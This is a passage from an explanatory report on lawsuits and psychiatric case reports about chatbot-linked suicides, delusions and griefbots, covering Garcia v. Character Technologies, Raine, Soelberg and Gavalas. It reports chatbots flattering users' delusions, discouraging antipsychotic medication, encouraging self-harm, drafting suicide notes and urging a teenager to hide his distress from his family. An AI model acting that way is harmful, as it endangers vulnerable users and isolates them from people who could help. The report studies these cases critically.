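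The company compared its chatbots to video game characters and social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway answered that the company needed to explain how its chatbots resembled them. Games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in a 2024 social media case. Barrett wrote that a platform makes an expressive choice when it writes an algorithm to remove posts with a particular view, but she asked whether the same is true when owners tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and let a language model determine what that means. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of such a tool, and said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was speech.

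This left the question open for later in the case. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) overstates the ruling when it says the judge ruled against the argument that the output was speech at all. The free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE also argued in a brief, quoted by Legal Newsline, that the First Amendment must protect AI output as it protects expression created with any other tool.

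Garcia's two positions are also in some tension. Her product claims depend on the company having deliberately chosen how its characters talk, while the doubt about whether their output is speech depends on no human having chosen what they express. Both could be true, since a company can decide that its characters should sound human without deciding on any message. But the more closely a company shapes a character's personality, the stronger its claim that the character's words are the company's own expression, and the harder it is for the company to disown them.

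### Google and the founders

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not make Google responsible for the app. But Garcia alleges that Shazeer and De Freitas first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google's safety and fairness policies had led it to refuse to release their earlier chatbot, LaMDA. By her account, Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a system's text. Google later supplied computing power, and Garcia says the product would not have existed without it. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

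Conway held that these facts, if true, could make Google liable as a component maker and for aiding and abetting Character.AI's wrongdoing. They are the most direct allegation in the case that anyone knew of the danger in advance. But they concern LaMDA, and Garcia would have had to prove that Character.AI was built on Google's own model and not just on similar, publicly available technology.

The founders argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on that point. One founder tried again to be dismissed from the case in August 2025, and Garcia was still opposing his dismissal in December, according to the timeline in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

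### A settlement before trial

The first public sign of a settlement came from Texas. Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026) reported that on 6 January 2026 the parties there asked the court to pause their case because of a deal that would probably resolve the similar suits too. A filing in Garcia's case followed the next day. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, for CNN, reported that the agreement included both founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases.

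Conway dismissed Garcia's case on 7 January, when the parties had agreed to settle only "in principle" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). They had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In February Law360 still described the settlement as pending, while an Orlando law firm claimed a share of the fees. The parties have not made the terms public.

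The Social Media Victims Law Center, the Seattle group that brought the families' suits, praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety in a statement quoted by Legal Newsline. Outsiders can't tell from the praise or the payment who was at fault.

The court therefore never decided whether the app was defective, whether the role play broke Florida law, whether Google shared responsibility, or whether the app caused Sewell's death. The speech question also remained unresolved. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, which does not bind other judges.

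The dispute about strict liability will continue in other cases. Garcia argued that companies should be liable for foreseeable harm to minors who use their products. John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted in JURIST, criticizes this approach. He fears that courts will see the injuries but overlook the less visible benefits, and so discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. His argument is weaker for sexual role play with a 14-year-old, which a company could prevent without giving up any obvious benefit.

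### What the other families alleged

The Texas suit contains the most serious allegation that a chatbot started a harmful conversation. Two parents, identified by initials, filed their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) on 9 December on behalf of their children. One family alleges that their 17-year-old son began to harm himself after a chatbot brought up self-harm unprompted and told him it had felt good for a moment. If so, the chatbot raised the idea first, which nobody has shown in the cases of Chail, Pierre or Sewell. Even an accurate transcript couldn't show whether he had already thought about self-harm or would have started anyway.

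After the same boy's parents limited his screen time, a chatbot allegedly compared such limits to emotional abuse that might drive someone to murder. This is close to the fear that a companion will cut users off from their families. It could happen without any intent to separate them, because teenagers often complain about their parents, and a sycophantic character will agree and may exaggerate the complaint. The Texas families also list isolation, depression and sexual solicitation among the app's alleged harms to children.

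On 15 September 2025 families filed three more suits, two in Colorado and one in New York. They blamed the companies for suicide, attempted suicide and sexual content, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. One suit concerned Juliana Peralta, who had reportedly confided her suicidal thoughts mainly to a persona based on Hero, a character in the video game *Omori*. Other personas, including some from *Harry Potter*, had sexually explicit conversations with her, which the chatbots often started.

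The accounts of Sewell's and Juliana's cases both describe sexual role play with a minor. The two children lived in different states and used different characters, so a single badly written persona is unlikely to be to blame. The complaints are not fully independent, because the same group of lawyers selected the cases and wrote the complaints. The messages are better evidence than the lawyers' descriptions, but without the full logs nobody can tell how much of the children's time on the app was spent in sexual conversation, or how often the chatbots started it.

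### Kentucky's complaint and what the company knew

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the filing in Garcia's case. A state that sues over unfair or deceptive business practices doesn't need to prove what caused a particular child's death. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) describes five counts, including claims that the company falsely presented the app as safe for young users and collected children's data without their parents' consent. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, the company's profits from the alleged practices and a permanent ban on those practices in the state.

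According to the complaint, the app accepted whatever birthdate a user entered until late 2025. Some chatbots imitated characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, programmes for children far younger than 12. Others called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors. Pennsylvania sued over such claims in May 2026, quoting a chatbot that said it was licensed to practise medicine in the state.

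In October 2026, Kentucky released parts of its complaint that it had kept secret. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes several of the conversations, which date from 2025. A chatbot called a user who was worried about their weight "ugly as hell" and "a whale", and recommended that they starve themselves for a week or two. When another user mentioned thoughts of self-harm, a chatbot suggested how to make it feel more intense. These chatbots encouraged the users and went beyond agreeing with them, adding cruelty or practical suggestions that the users had not asked for.

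In March 2025 someone emailed the company's help centre to report a chatbot. The email included one message that called the user "just a kid who have mental illness" and another that told them to throw themselves off a bridge. If the email is authentic, the company had received a specific warning about its chatbots' behaviour, though the email doesn't show who read it or what they did about it.

The dates are more damaging to the company than the email. Garcia had sued in October 2024, and the company had announced its separate model for under-18s that December, so in 2025 it could hardly claim not to know that its characters might encourage self-harm. The conversations suggest that its filters still failed, although Kentucky says only that some of the people involved were children, without giving ages. Any adults would have been using a model with fewer restrictions, so failures in their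 conversations would be weak evidence about the protections for teenagers.

When Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, the chatbots did not repeat it. This is some evidence of improvement, but one reporter's test can't rule out a rare failure on an app with more than 20 million monthly users. By then the company had also ended open-ended chat for under-18s, partly, it said, because of questions from regulators (Fortune, 2025). Kentucky alleges that the company's age checks don't work.

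Character.AI declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Two days later, dozens of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety. In their notice, they accused the company of marketing the app as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*). The notice relies partly on Kentucky's complaint, so it adds little independent evidence of what the company knew. No court has ruled on Kentucky's allegations.

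The claim that children had access to the app is the easiest to establish. The app's own rating allowed 12-year-olds, and Pew's polling shows that teenagers used it. The record in Sewell's case includes sexual role play with a minor. The evidence about crisis response is weaker. Garcia alleges that the "therapist" character purported to give licensed advice to a user who had identified himself as a minor with symptoms of poor mental health, but the order doesn't reproduce that conversation. Garcia (2025) also told a Senate committee that the app's memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". If she is right, the company held information that it could have used to recognise a child in danger.

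### Why causation stayed unproved

The company could have argued that Sewell's heavy use of the app was a symptom of his illness. Frances and colleagues expect this to be the first defence in such cases. Joe Simpson, one of the two forensic psychiatrists among them, compares the problem to the long debate about whether cannabis causes psychosis or people who are becoming psychotic use more cannabis. He says experts can usually diagnose a patient and describe the damage, but there is too little research on chatbots for them to agree on the cause.

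Sewell's case has evidence on both sides. His parents noticed the change in him within a couple of months of the download, and his journal shows that his attachment was more than role-play and describes distress when he was away from the character. But the timing comes from his mother's complaint, and many 14-year-old boys withdraw from their families or give up a sport for other reasons. He also had a diagnosed mood disorder, had lost his phone five days before his death, and had access to a gun. Losing the phone might have been unbearable because it separated him from Daenerys, or because it was one more conflict at a bad time.

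A trial could have brought out the complete logs, the therapist's testimony and the company's internal messages. Simpson also considers a legal argument that closely matches the fear of total control. A plaintiff could claim undue influence, arguing that the chatbot dominated a person enough to override their free will. He thinks this claim would be hard to win because the law requires the influencer to benefit from the decision, and a chatbot gains nothing from a user's death.

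Garcia's design claims didn't depend on such complete domination. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent for designing Instagram and YouTube to be addictive. Juries can therefore accept this kind of argument, though one might have decided differently in Sewell's case.

The sexual role play should be compared with a different alternative, a version of the app that refused to engage in it with a 14-year-old. That alternative was realistic, whatever caused Sewell's death. Less than ten months after he died, Character.AI introduced a separate model for minors, which was at least an attempt to build such a version.

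## Delusions and suicides linked to general-purpose chatbots

The documented cases closest to the fear of merged minds are conversations in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. Some of the best-documented examples involve ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design as a romantic or fictional character. People began using it for homework, writing or practical questions, and a few came to treat it as a confidant with its own name.

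Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive in Connecticut, called ChatGPT "Bobby" and considered it his best friend. In August 2025 he killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had posted many of his conversations with the chatbot on YouTube and Instagram.

### How a false belief grows in conversation

Soelberg told ChatGPT that the new packaging on a vodka bottle meant someone was trying to poison him. ChatGPT replied that this "fits a covert, plausible-deniability style kill attempt". The reply accepted his suspicion and made it harder to disprove, because a harmless-looking bottle would normally count against a poisoning plot but is what a covert attempt would look like.

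Researchers attribute such exchanges to a combination of ordinary chatbot features. A model generates its reply by continuing the conversation, so when a user states a suspicion, the reply tends to adopt the user's wording and assumptions. Sycophancy then leads the model to agree with the suspicion. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which popular models validated users 50 percent more than humans did, even in potentially harmful situations. The model can also invent supporting details, because it produces plausible text whether or not the content is true.

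A chatbot with memory can bring back a guess from an earlier conversation as an established fact. Meanwhile, the user starts to see personal meaning in neutral things, which psychiatrists call aberrant salience. Soelberg asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. It told him he had a "great eye" and connected symbols on the receipt with his mother and a demon. Each such discovery gave him more to discuss with ChatGPT in the next conversation.

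The delusions usually take a while to develop. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe people who first come to trust a chatbot with everyday tasks and then move on to personal or philosophical subjects, often when they are lonely or short of sleep. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites another team's term for this process, an "amplification spiral". The process remains a hypothesis, which researchers have inferred from case reports and the known behavior of language models.

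Some psychiatrists compare the process to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person passes a delusion on to another. The comparison captures how the belief gets stronger, but it treats the chatbot too much like a second person, who would still hold the belief the next day. The delusion shapes the chatbot's replies only while the conversation or saved notes remain in the text it is continuing. If the user deletes them, the next conversation starts with no trace of the plot. The same model also helps other people with unrelated tasks while it is discussing poisoned vodka with one man.

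Only one mind changes, so the strong form of the fear doesn't fit. The weaker form, in which the user stops checking the shared story against anything outside it, describes Soelberg's case. ChatGPT told him that he was sane and that his risk of delusion was "near zero", which gave him less reason to ask anyone else.

### Three clinical reports

Soelberg chose which conversations to publish, and no doctor examined him for a case report. Three reports that psychiatrists published in 2026 contain more medical detail.

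In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the London psychiatrists Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, and slept about five hours in total over six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its link with AI. He also talked at length with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, and later gave the psychiatrists a transcript.

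When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT agreed only in the sense that his perception had shifted, but told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". When he asked what mania was, it answered that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care", which implied that his asking was a sign he was well. It later said that his state could look like mania or psychosis to people who lacked "the full context of your inner awakening". It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed. He refused the drug and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

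In the transcript, ChatGPT also gave him some sensible advice, telling him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it gave him branding ideas for publicising his revelations as well. Shah and Morrin found no sign that he had asked for such enthusiastic support, though he could have done so in a separate chat they didn't see.

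Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, started him on olanzapine and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks and went home, then spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private unit, where his remaining symptoms cleared. He later described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The conversation they read began after he had taken the drugs. He had also lost a lot of sleep and was dealing with gambling debts, stress at work and the death of a parent a few years earlier. There is better evidence that ChatGPT affected his treatment, because he named its advice as an influence at the time. The advice was probably not his only reason for stopping olanzapine, since he stopped taking it again in the private unit, after his care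 team had restricted his use of ChatGPT.

Refused medication is also central to the case in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026). The patient, a 19-year-old with a history of social anxiety, already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission when he entered a programme for first episodes of psychosis. Doctors prescribed paliperidone, another antipsychotic, but after six weeks he had improved little and had become more secretive.

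He spent most evenings talking to a chatbot he called Noah, which he described as "the only person that understands me". A peer-support worker he trusted confirmed that he talked to it for several hours a day. Noah had repeatedly agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

His doctors switched him to long-acting injections so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a pill. They talked with him about what Noah's advice had done to his health rather than arguing about whether it was right. With their help, he deleted the chat history, disabled the chatbot's memory and started attending an in-person support group. Over about three months, he became less convinced of his delusions and began to complain that Noah had misled him.

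The report doesn't name the product or quote any chat logs, so Noah's advice is known only second-hand. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that the drug may have failed for other reasons, such as the patient's poor insight into his illness. His recovery doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed either, because the injections, the support group and the reduced chatbot use came at about the same time. They note, however, that his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections.

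In the youngest patient's case, heavy chatbot use came before the breakdown. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

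That content resembles her delusions closely enough to make some influence plausible. But she had a history of anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts, and a family history of mood disorder. Other children had bullied her, and she was under pressure at school. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a viral infection. The manic symptoms cleared within three weeks of intensive treatment at home. About two months after she first went to hospital, she became depressed and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, which could explain the mania even if the chatbot had no influence.

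The chatbot may also have harmed her simply by keeping her awake. She recalled staying up at night for five hours to talk to it, "like a replacement friend", and sleep loss can help bring on mania. An exciting video game that kept her up might have had the same effect.

### Whether a chatbot can cause psychosis

Journalists and some clinicians call such cases "AI psychosis". Kahlon and colleagues point out that this is not an established diagnosis. The term means only that psychotic symptoms appeared or got worse while the person was using a chatbot. They cite a review of 26 apparent cases of psychosis during heavy chatbot use. Such a review can't show how often psychosis occurs among users, or whether these people would have developed it without the chatbot, because doctors and journalists write up the cases in which something went wrong.

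Mental illness may also cause heavy chatbot use. A person who is becoming manic sleeps little, talks a lot and is full of ideas, and a chatbot will answer at four in the morning when friends won't, so heavy use could be an early symptom. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that illness drives people to intensive chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. They cite a Danish review of psychiatric notes that identified 38 patients with documented harm from chatbots, most commonly delusions, suicidality and self-harm. These people were already psychiatric patients, so the review can't show that chatbots make healthy people ill. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure doesn't show whether the signs appeared before or after the chatbot use.

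The three clinical reports best fit the view that a chatbot can worsen an illness it did not cause. This view also needs less evidence, because doctors don't need to know what started a delusion to see the danger in telling a psychotic patient to skip an antipsychotic. A better reply was realistic. When Shah and Morrin's patient put the same prompt into a different language model, he got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor or other health professional. But one prompt is a much easier test than a long, emotional conversation, in which the other model might still have eventually given a harmful reply.

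According to a systematic review that Kahlon and colleagues cite, it is unclear whether a chatbot can produce psychosis in someone with no vulnerability to it. This will be hard to find out, because vulnerability often becomes apparent only with the first episode. The man who took the mushrooms had no psychiatric history either.

### Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams

The lawsuits, most of which concern suicide, raise the same problem of causation. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began to confide suicidal thoughts to it that November. The Raines allege that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively, but that it gave him information about suicide methods from January 2025 and later helped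 him draft a suicide note.

The complaint also describes ChatGPT coming between Adam and his family, which makes this the case so far that most resembles the isolating companion of fiction. ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt, and said that his brother knew only the version of Adam that Adam had let him see. When Adam wanted to leave a sign in his room so that his family would step in, it allegedly urged him not to. The Raines included chat logs with their suit, so these claims don't rest on memory alone, though the family chose which passages to highlight.

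In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, had also sought information from another AI system and a website about suicide, and had got around warnings by pretending to be creating a character. *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, a May 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports OpenAI's arguments that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product liability law, and that forbidding it to discuss self-harm would violate the First Amendment.

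Both accounts of the conversations could be largely true. If ChatGPT referred Adam to help 100 times, it was detecting danger in many of his messages. The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing. A crisis message offers little protection if the conversation then continues as before. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but they don't justify a reply that advised him against letting his family find out.

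The executor of Suzanne Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of her son Soelberg's delusional thinking. Soelberg had told ChatGPT that his mother was trying to drug him through his car's air vents. ChatGPT expressed belief in the story and prompted him to test whether she was a spy.

The messages reported from Soelberg's videos show ChatGPT endorsing his belief in a plot against him, but they don't show it telling him to hurt his mother, Adams. Some coverage went further and said that a chatbot had convinced him to commit murder. Police reports going back to late 2018, well before ChatGPT's release in 2022, also describe alcoholism and suicide threats and attempts. Still, the case shows a danger that warnings to the user can't fully address, because Adams took no part in the conversations that cast her as a poisoner and would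 never have seen a crisis message shown to her son.

### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

The first wrongful-death suit over Gemini makes a much stronger claim about control. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Floridian going through a divorce, began using Gemini for ordinary purposes such as help with his writing. He died about two months later, and his father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026.

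*Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) summarises the allegations. Gavalas spoke to Gemini's synthetic voice as if it were his wife, and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. Gemini allegedly guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" there and destroy all records and witnesses. In late September 2025 he went to the area with knives and tactical gear, looking for a humanoid robot and a truck that never appeared. He killed himself a few days later. Gemini had drafted a suicide note that described his death as uploading his consciousness "to be with his AI wife in a pocket universe".

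If the full logs support this account, Gemini came up with a violent plan and told a user to carry it out. The published messages in the Chail and Pierre cases don't show a chatbot doing this. Gavalas also seems to have expected a literal merging of minds. No merger took place, but believing in one can be fatal. Chail and Soelberg both expected to meet their chatbots after death, and Eliza told Pierre they would be together in paradise. Desperate people may bring this idea of union to the conversation, or the models may draw it from the many love stories in their training data.

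Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. It adds that Google's models usually handle such conversations well but "are not perfect". Reminding Gavalas that Gemini was AI would not have contradicted his belief that he was talking to a conscious AI. The hotline referrals are more relevant, but the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told O'Brien it wasn't clear whether Google's human reviewers had ever received the most alarming conversations.

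Google asked the court to dismiss the suit in May 2026. It argued that the claims are about what Gemini wrote rather than how it was designed, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). In July it added that nobody can sue over a hazard found in "words and ideas" exchanged with a general-purpose AI model, as MLex reports in *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). Judge Conway had let Garcia's design claims against Character.AI proceed, but design and content may be harder to separate in the Google case, since the mission, the marriage and the pocket universe all consisted of conversation.

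### The suits of 2026

By May 2026, people had filed more than two dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and other chatbot makers, according to The Star. California's courts have grouped most of the cases against OpenAI into one proceeding. Many concern GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

Some of these cases involve no delusion. Sam Nelson, a California college student, asked ChatGPT how to use illicit drugs safely. At first it refused and told him to seek medical help, but over time it began to advise him and sometimes encourage him. He died in May 2025 after asking it about combining substances. In his family's account, as in the Raines', the replies became more dangerous the longer the user kept coming back. OpenAI responded that the conversations took place on an earlier version and that it has continued to strengthen its safeguards. Even if today's ChatGPT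 is safer, that is little evidence of whether the earlier version was safe enough.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the newspaper that OpenAI's defences have merit. Most of the suits claim complex psychological effects, which he thinks are usually impossible to trace to a single cause. His argument is reasonable, because the histories in these cases nearly always include illness, drugs or family trouble. But some plaintiffs claim only that ChatGPT made existing problems worse, so they don't need to prove that a chatbot can start an illness. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT deepened delusions he already had and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

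OpenAI has also argued that it can't foresee what users will do. A woman sued it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI won't be able to plead ignorance in every case. In Canada, it had identified a user's account for promoting violence and considered alerting the police, months before she killed eight people.

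No court is known to have decided whether ChatGPT or Gemini caused any of these deaths or illnesses. State governments may obtain a ruling against OpenAI without proving causation. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicide, and that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make people dependent. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one investigation than to eight separate ones.

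Private plaintiffs filed five more suits against OpenAI that week. Three of them, as described by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), bear on the dispute over causation. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems, died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. It allegedly led him, unprompted, into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. A police investigation reportedly found no family or emotional cause. If the logs confirm this account, the case would be much stronger evidence than the earlier ones that a chatbot can create a wish to die. But teenagers can hide their distress well, and so far only the family's side has described the conversations. In the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Both are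 recovering, so unlike most of the people in these cases, they could testify about what they believed and when.

Google faces another suit, over a 13-year-old girl. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) says that Gemini appeared in the search engine on her school laptop without her seeking it out, and that within months she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. It allegedly diagnosed her with several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. The suit includes a claim under California's new law on companion chatbots, so the court may have to decide whether a search engine can be a companion chatbot.

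## Chatbots that imitate the dead and other real people

The chatbots in the cases described so far played an angel, a fictional queen or an invented wife. A griefbot imitates a real person who has died, and the fear is that it will trap mourners as one trapped the fictional widow in "Be Right Back". Most mourners who have told journalists or researchers about using griefbots say the bots helped. The better-documented harms have been to people who never agreed to the imitation.

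One way to make a griefbot is to train a language model further on the dead person's messages, which makes it more likely to produce the same phrases. The other, which needs no technical skill, is to leave the model unchanged and put a description of the person and some sample messages before each conversation, as companion apps do with an invented persona. Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a griefbot for at least a month, and 17 of them had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. One woman, who used a different app, wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. Some platforms can also copy a voice from old recordings.

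Such a chatbot can reproduce turns of phrase, nicknames and any facts the mourner supplies. Otherwise it has no information about what the dead person never wrote down, and the messages may show only how that person talked to one friend or one child. When a conversation goes beyond this material, the model still writes something plausible. One of Li and Lan's interviewees showed her "AI grandmother" an old photo, and it described a windy day when she had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the scene or the chatbot had made it up.

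Mourners also shape the copy to suit themselves. The same woman left out anything she thought would shame the family. Another said she would gradually forget her father's stern side because she didn't want him to become like that. Unlike the widow in *Black Mirror*, these users tended to correct the copy's mistakes or explain them away. One man attributed his griefbot's memory lapses to his uncle's old age.

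### Joshua Barbeau and Eugenia Kuyda

The best-known real case like the widow's is that of Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian freelance writer. His fiancée, Jessica Pereira, died of a rare liver disease in 2012, at 23. Newshub's *Man creates $5 AI bot to chat with dead fiancee* (2021) reports that in September 2020 he paid US$5 for an account on Project December, a website that ran on OpenAI's model GPT-3, and gave it her old Facebook and text messages. According to the San Francisco Chronicle, he hadn't expected it to work because he assumed no chatbot could replicate her voice.

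Barbeau talked to the simulation of Pereira for hours, fell asleep, and then started again. Jason Fagone, who reported the story, told Apple News that Barbeau wanted to say things he wished he had said while Pereira was alive. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* reprints the end of that conversation, in which Barbeau wrote, "It fulfilled something in me," and promised to come back. The chatbot replied that he deserved happiness and that it would be waiting for him.

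Fagone says that this first conversation was by far the longest Barbeau ever had with the simulation. Although a line like that could keep a grieving man coming back every night, Barbeau may have got much of what he wanted early on.

Project December also had a built-in ending, which Knox and colleagues say AI companions lack. Users bought a limited amount of time with a chatbot, and by design its replies became more and more garbled until the time ran out. The ending itself could be upsetting. IFLScience's *Project December* mentions a user who reported that a chatbot had begged not to die.

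Replika, the app on which Chail created Sarai, grew out of a griefbot. After its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, lost her closest friend, Roman Mazurenko, she spent three months gathering his old text messages. She left out those that felt too personal, and developers at her company, Luka, fed the rest into a neural network. ArtsJournal's *When Her Best Friend Was Killed*, which quotes The Verge's account, says that she wanted one more chance to speak with him, but doubted whether she was doing the right thing and sometimes had nightmares about it. According to The Daily Beast's *You’ll Never Be Alone Again With This One Weird Chatbot Trick*, she knew "Be Right Back", made the chatbot only for her own solace, and used it almost every day, though daily use doesn't show that she was unable to stop.

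Luka then made a version of the Mazurenko chatbot public in its app. Kuyda told Quartz that strangers began writing to the company to ask for chatbots of themselves or of loved ones they had lost. In 2017 Luka released Replika, which learned from its living user instead of a dead person's messages. Kuyda had left out some messages to protect Mazurenko's privacy, but nobody could ask him whether he wanted strangers talking to an imitation of him.

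### What bereaved users told researchers

For *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners, nine of them men, recruited through Facebook, Reddit and chatbot forums. Five had used a chatbot to simulate the person who died. The other five had used Replika mainly as a friend or romantic partner.

The researchers describe the feedback as almost overwhelmingly positive. They had worried that mourners would withdraw from other people, but many participants stressed how much they still valued their friends and families. A man who had never been close to his father found it "strangely therapeutic" to have the conversation they had missed, and said he knew it was a simulation. The only woman in the study used a chatbot of her father late at night, when she was alone, though she found talking to friends and family more effective. Most complaints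 were about technical failures, such as nonsensical replies in the middle of an emotional conversation.

One of the strongest attachments in the study was a widower's to a Replika chatbot that did not imitate a real person. He had used it as a virtual girlfriend for two and a half years and called it "more like a replacement" for his wife. He believed it had saved his life, and he had since made new friends and started visiting his parents for coffee. If mourners do get trapped in attachments to chatbots, this may be as likely to happen with an ordinary companion as with one that imitates the dead.

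Anna Xygkou, who led the study, told Undark (2024) that most of the ten had talked to their chatbots for less than a year, as a transitional stage while their grief was most intense. That is evidence against the fear. One software engineer had used a chatbot of his father on and off for five years, but by then he opened it mainly so his daughter could talk to a grandfather she had never met.

Most of Li and Lan's interviewees also reported relief. One had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She felt forgiven when she talked to the simulation, though she knew it wasn't real. Many were wary of becoming dependent. A man who had simulated a dead friend said he was afraid of truly treating it as that friend and getting hurt again.

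Neither study can show whether griefbots help or harm people on average. Xygkou and colleagues note that roughly one bereaved person in ten develops prolonged grief disorder, in which intense yearning and distress persist for more than six or twelve months. A useful test would compare griefbot users with similar mourners who don't use one, but neither study did this. Both teams recruited volunteers online, where they were likely to find enthusiasts and miss people who had tried a griefbot once and hated it. The studies also provide little evidence about romantic partners, since only two of the 36 interviewees had simulated a dead partner and half of the Chinese group had lost a grandparent.

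Distorted memories may be a more realistic worry than captivity. In posts collected for *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), one Character.AI user compared talking to a chatbot of a dead person with talking at a grave, while others feared that the chatbot would overwrite their real memories. Unlike a grave, a chatbot can invent stories about the dead person. Nobody has yet measured how often these stories turn into false memories, or whether they distress the mourner.

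### The missing case of the trapped mourner

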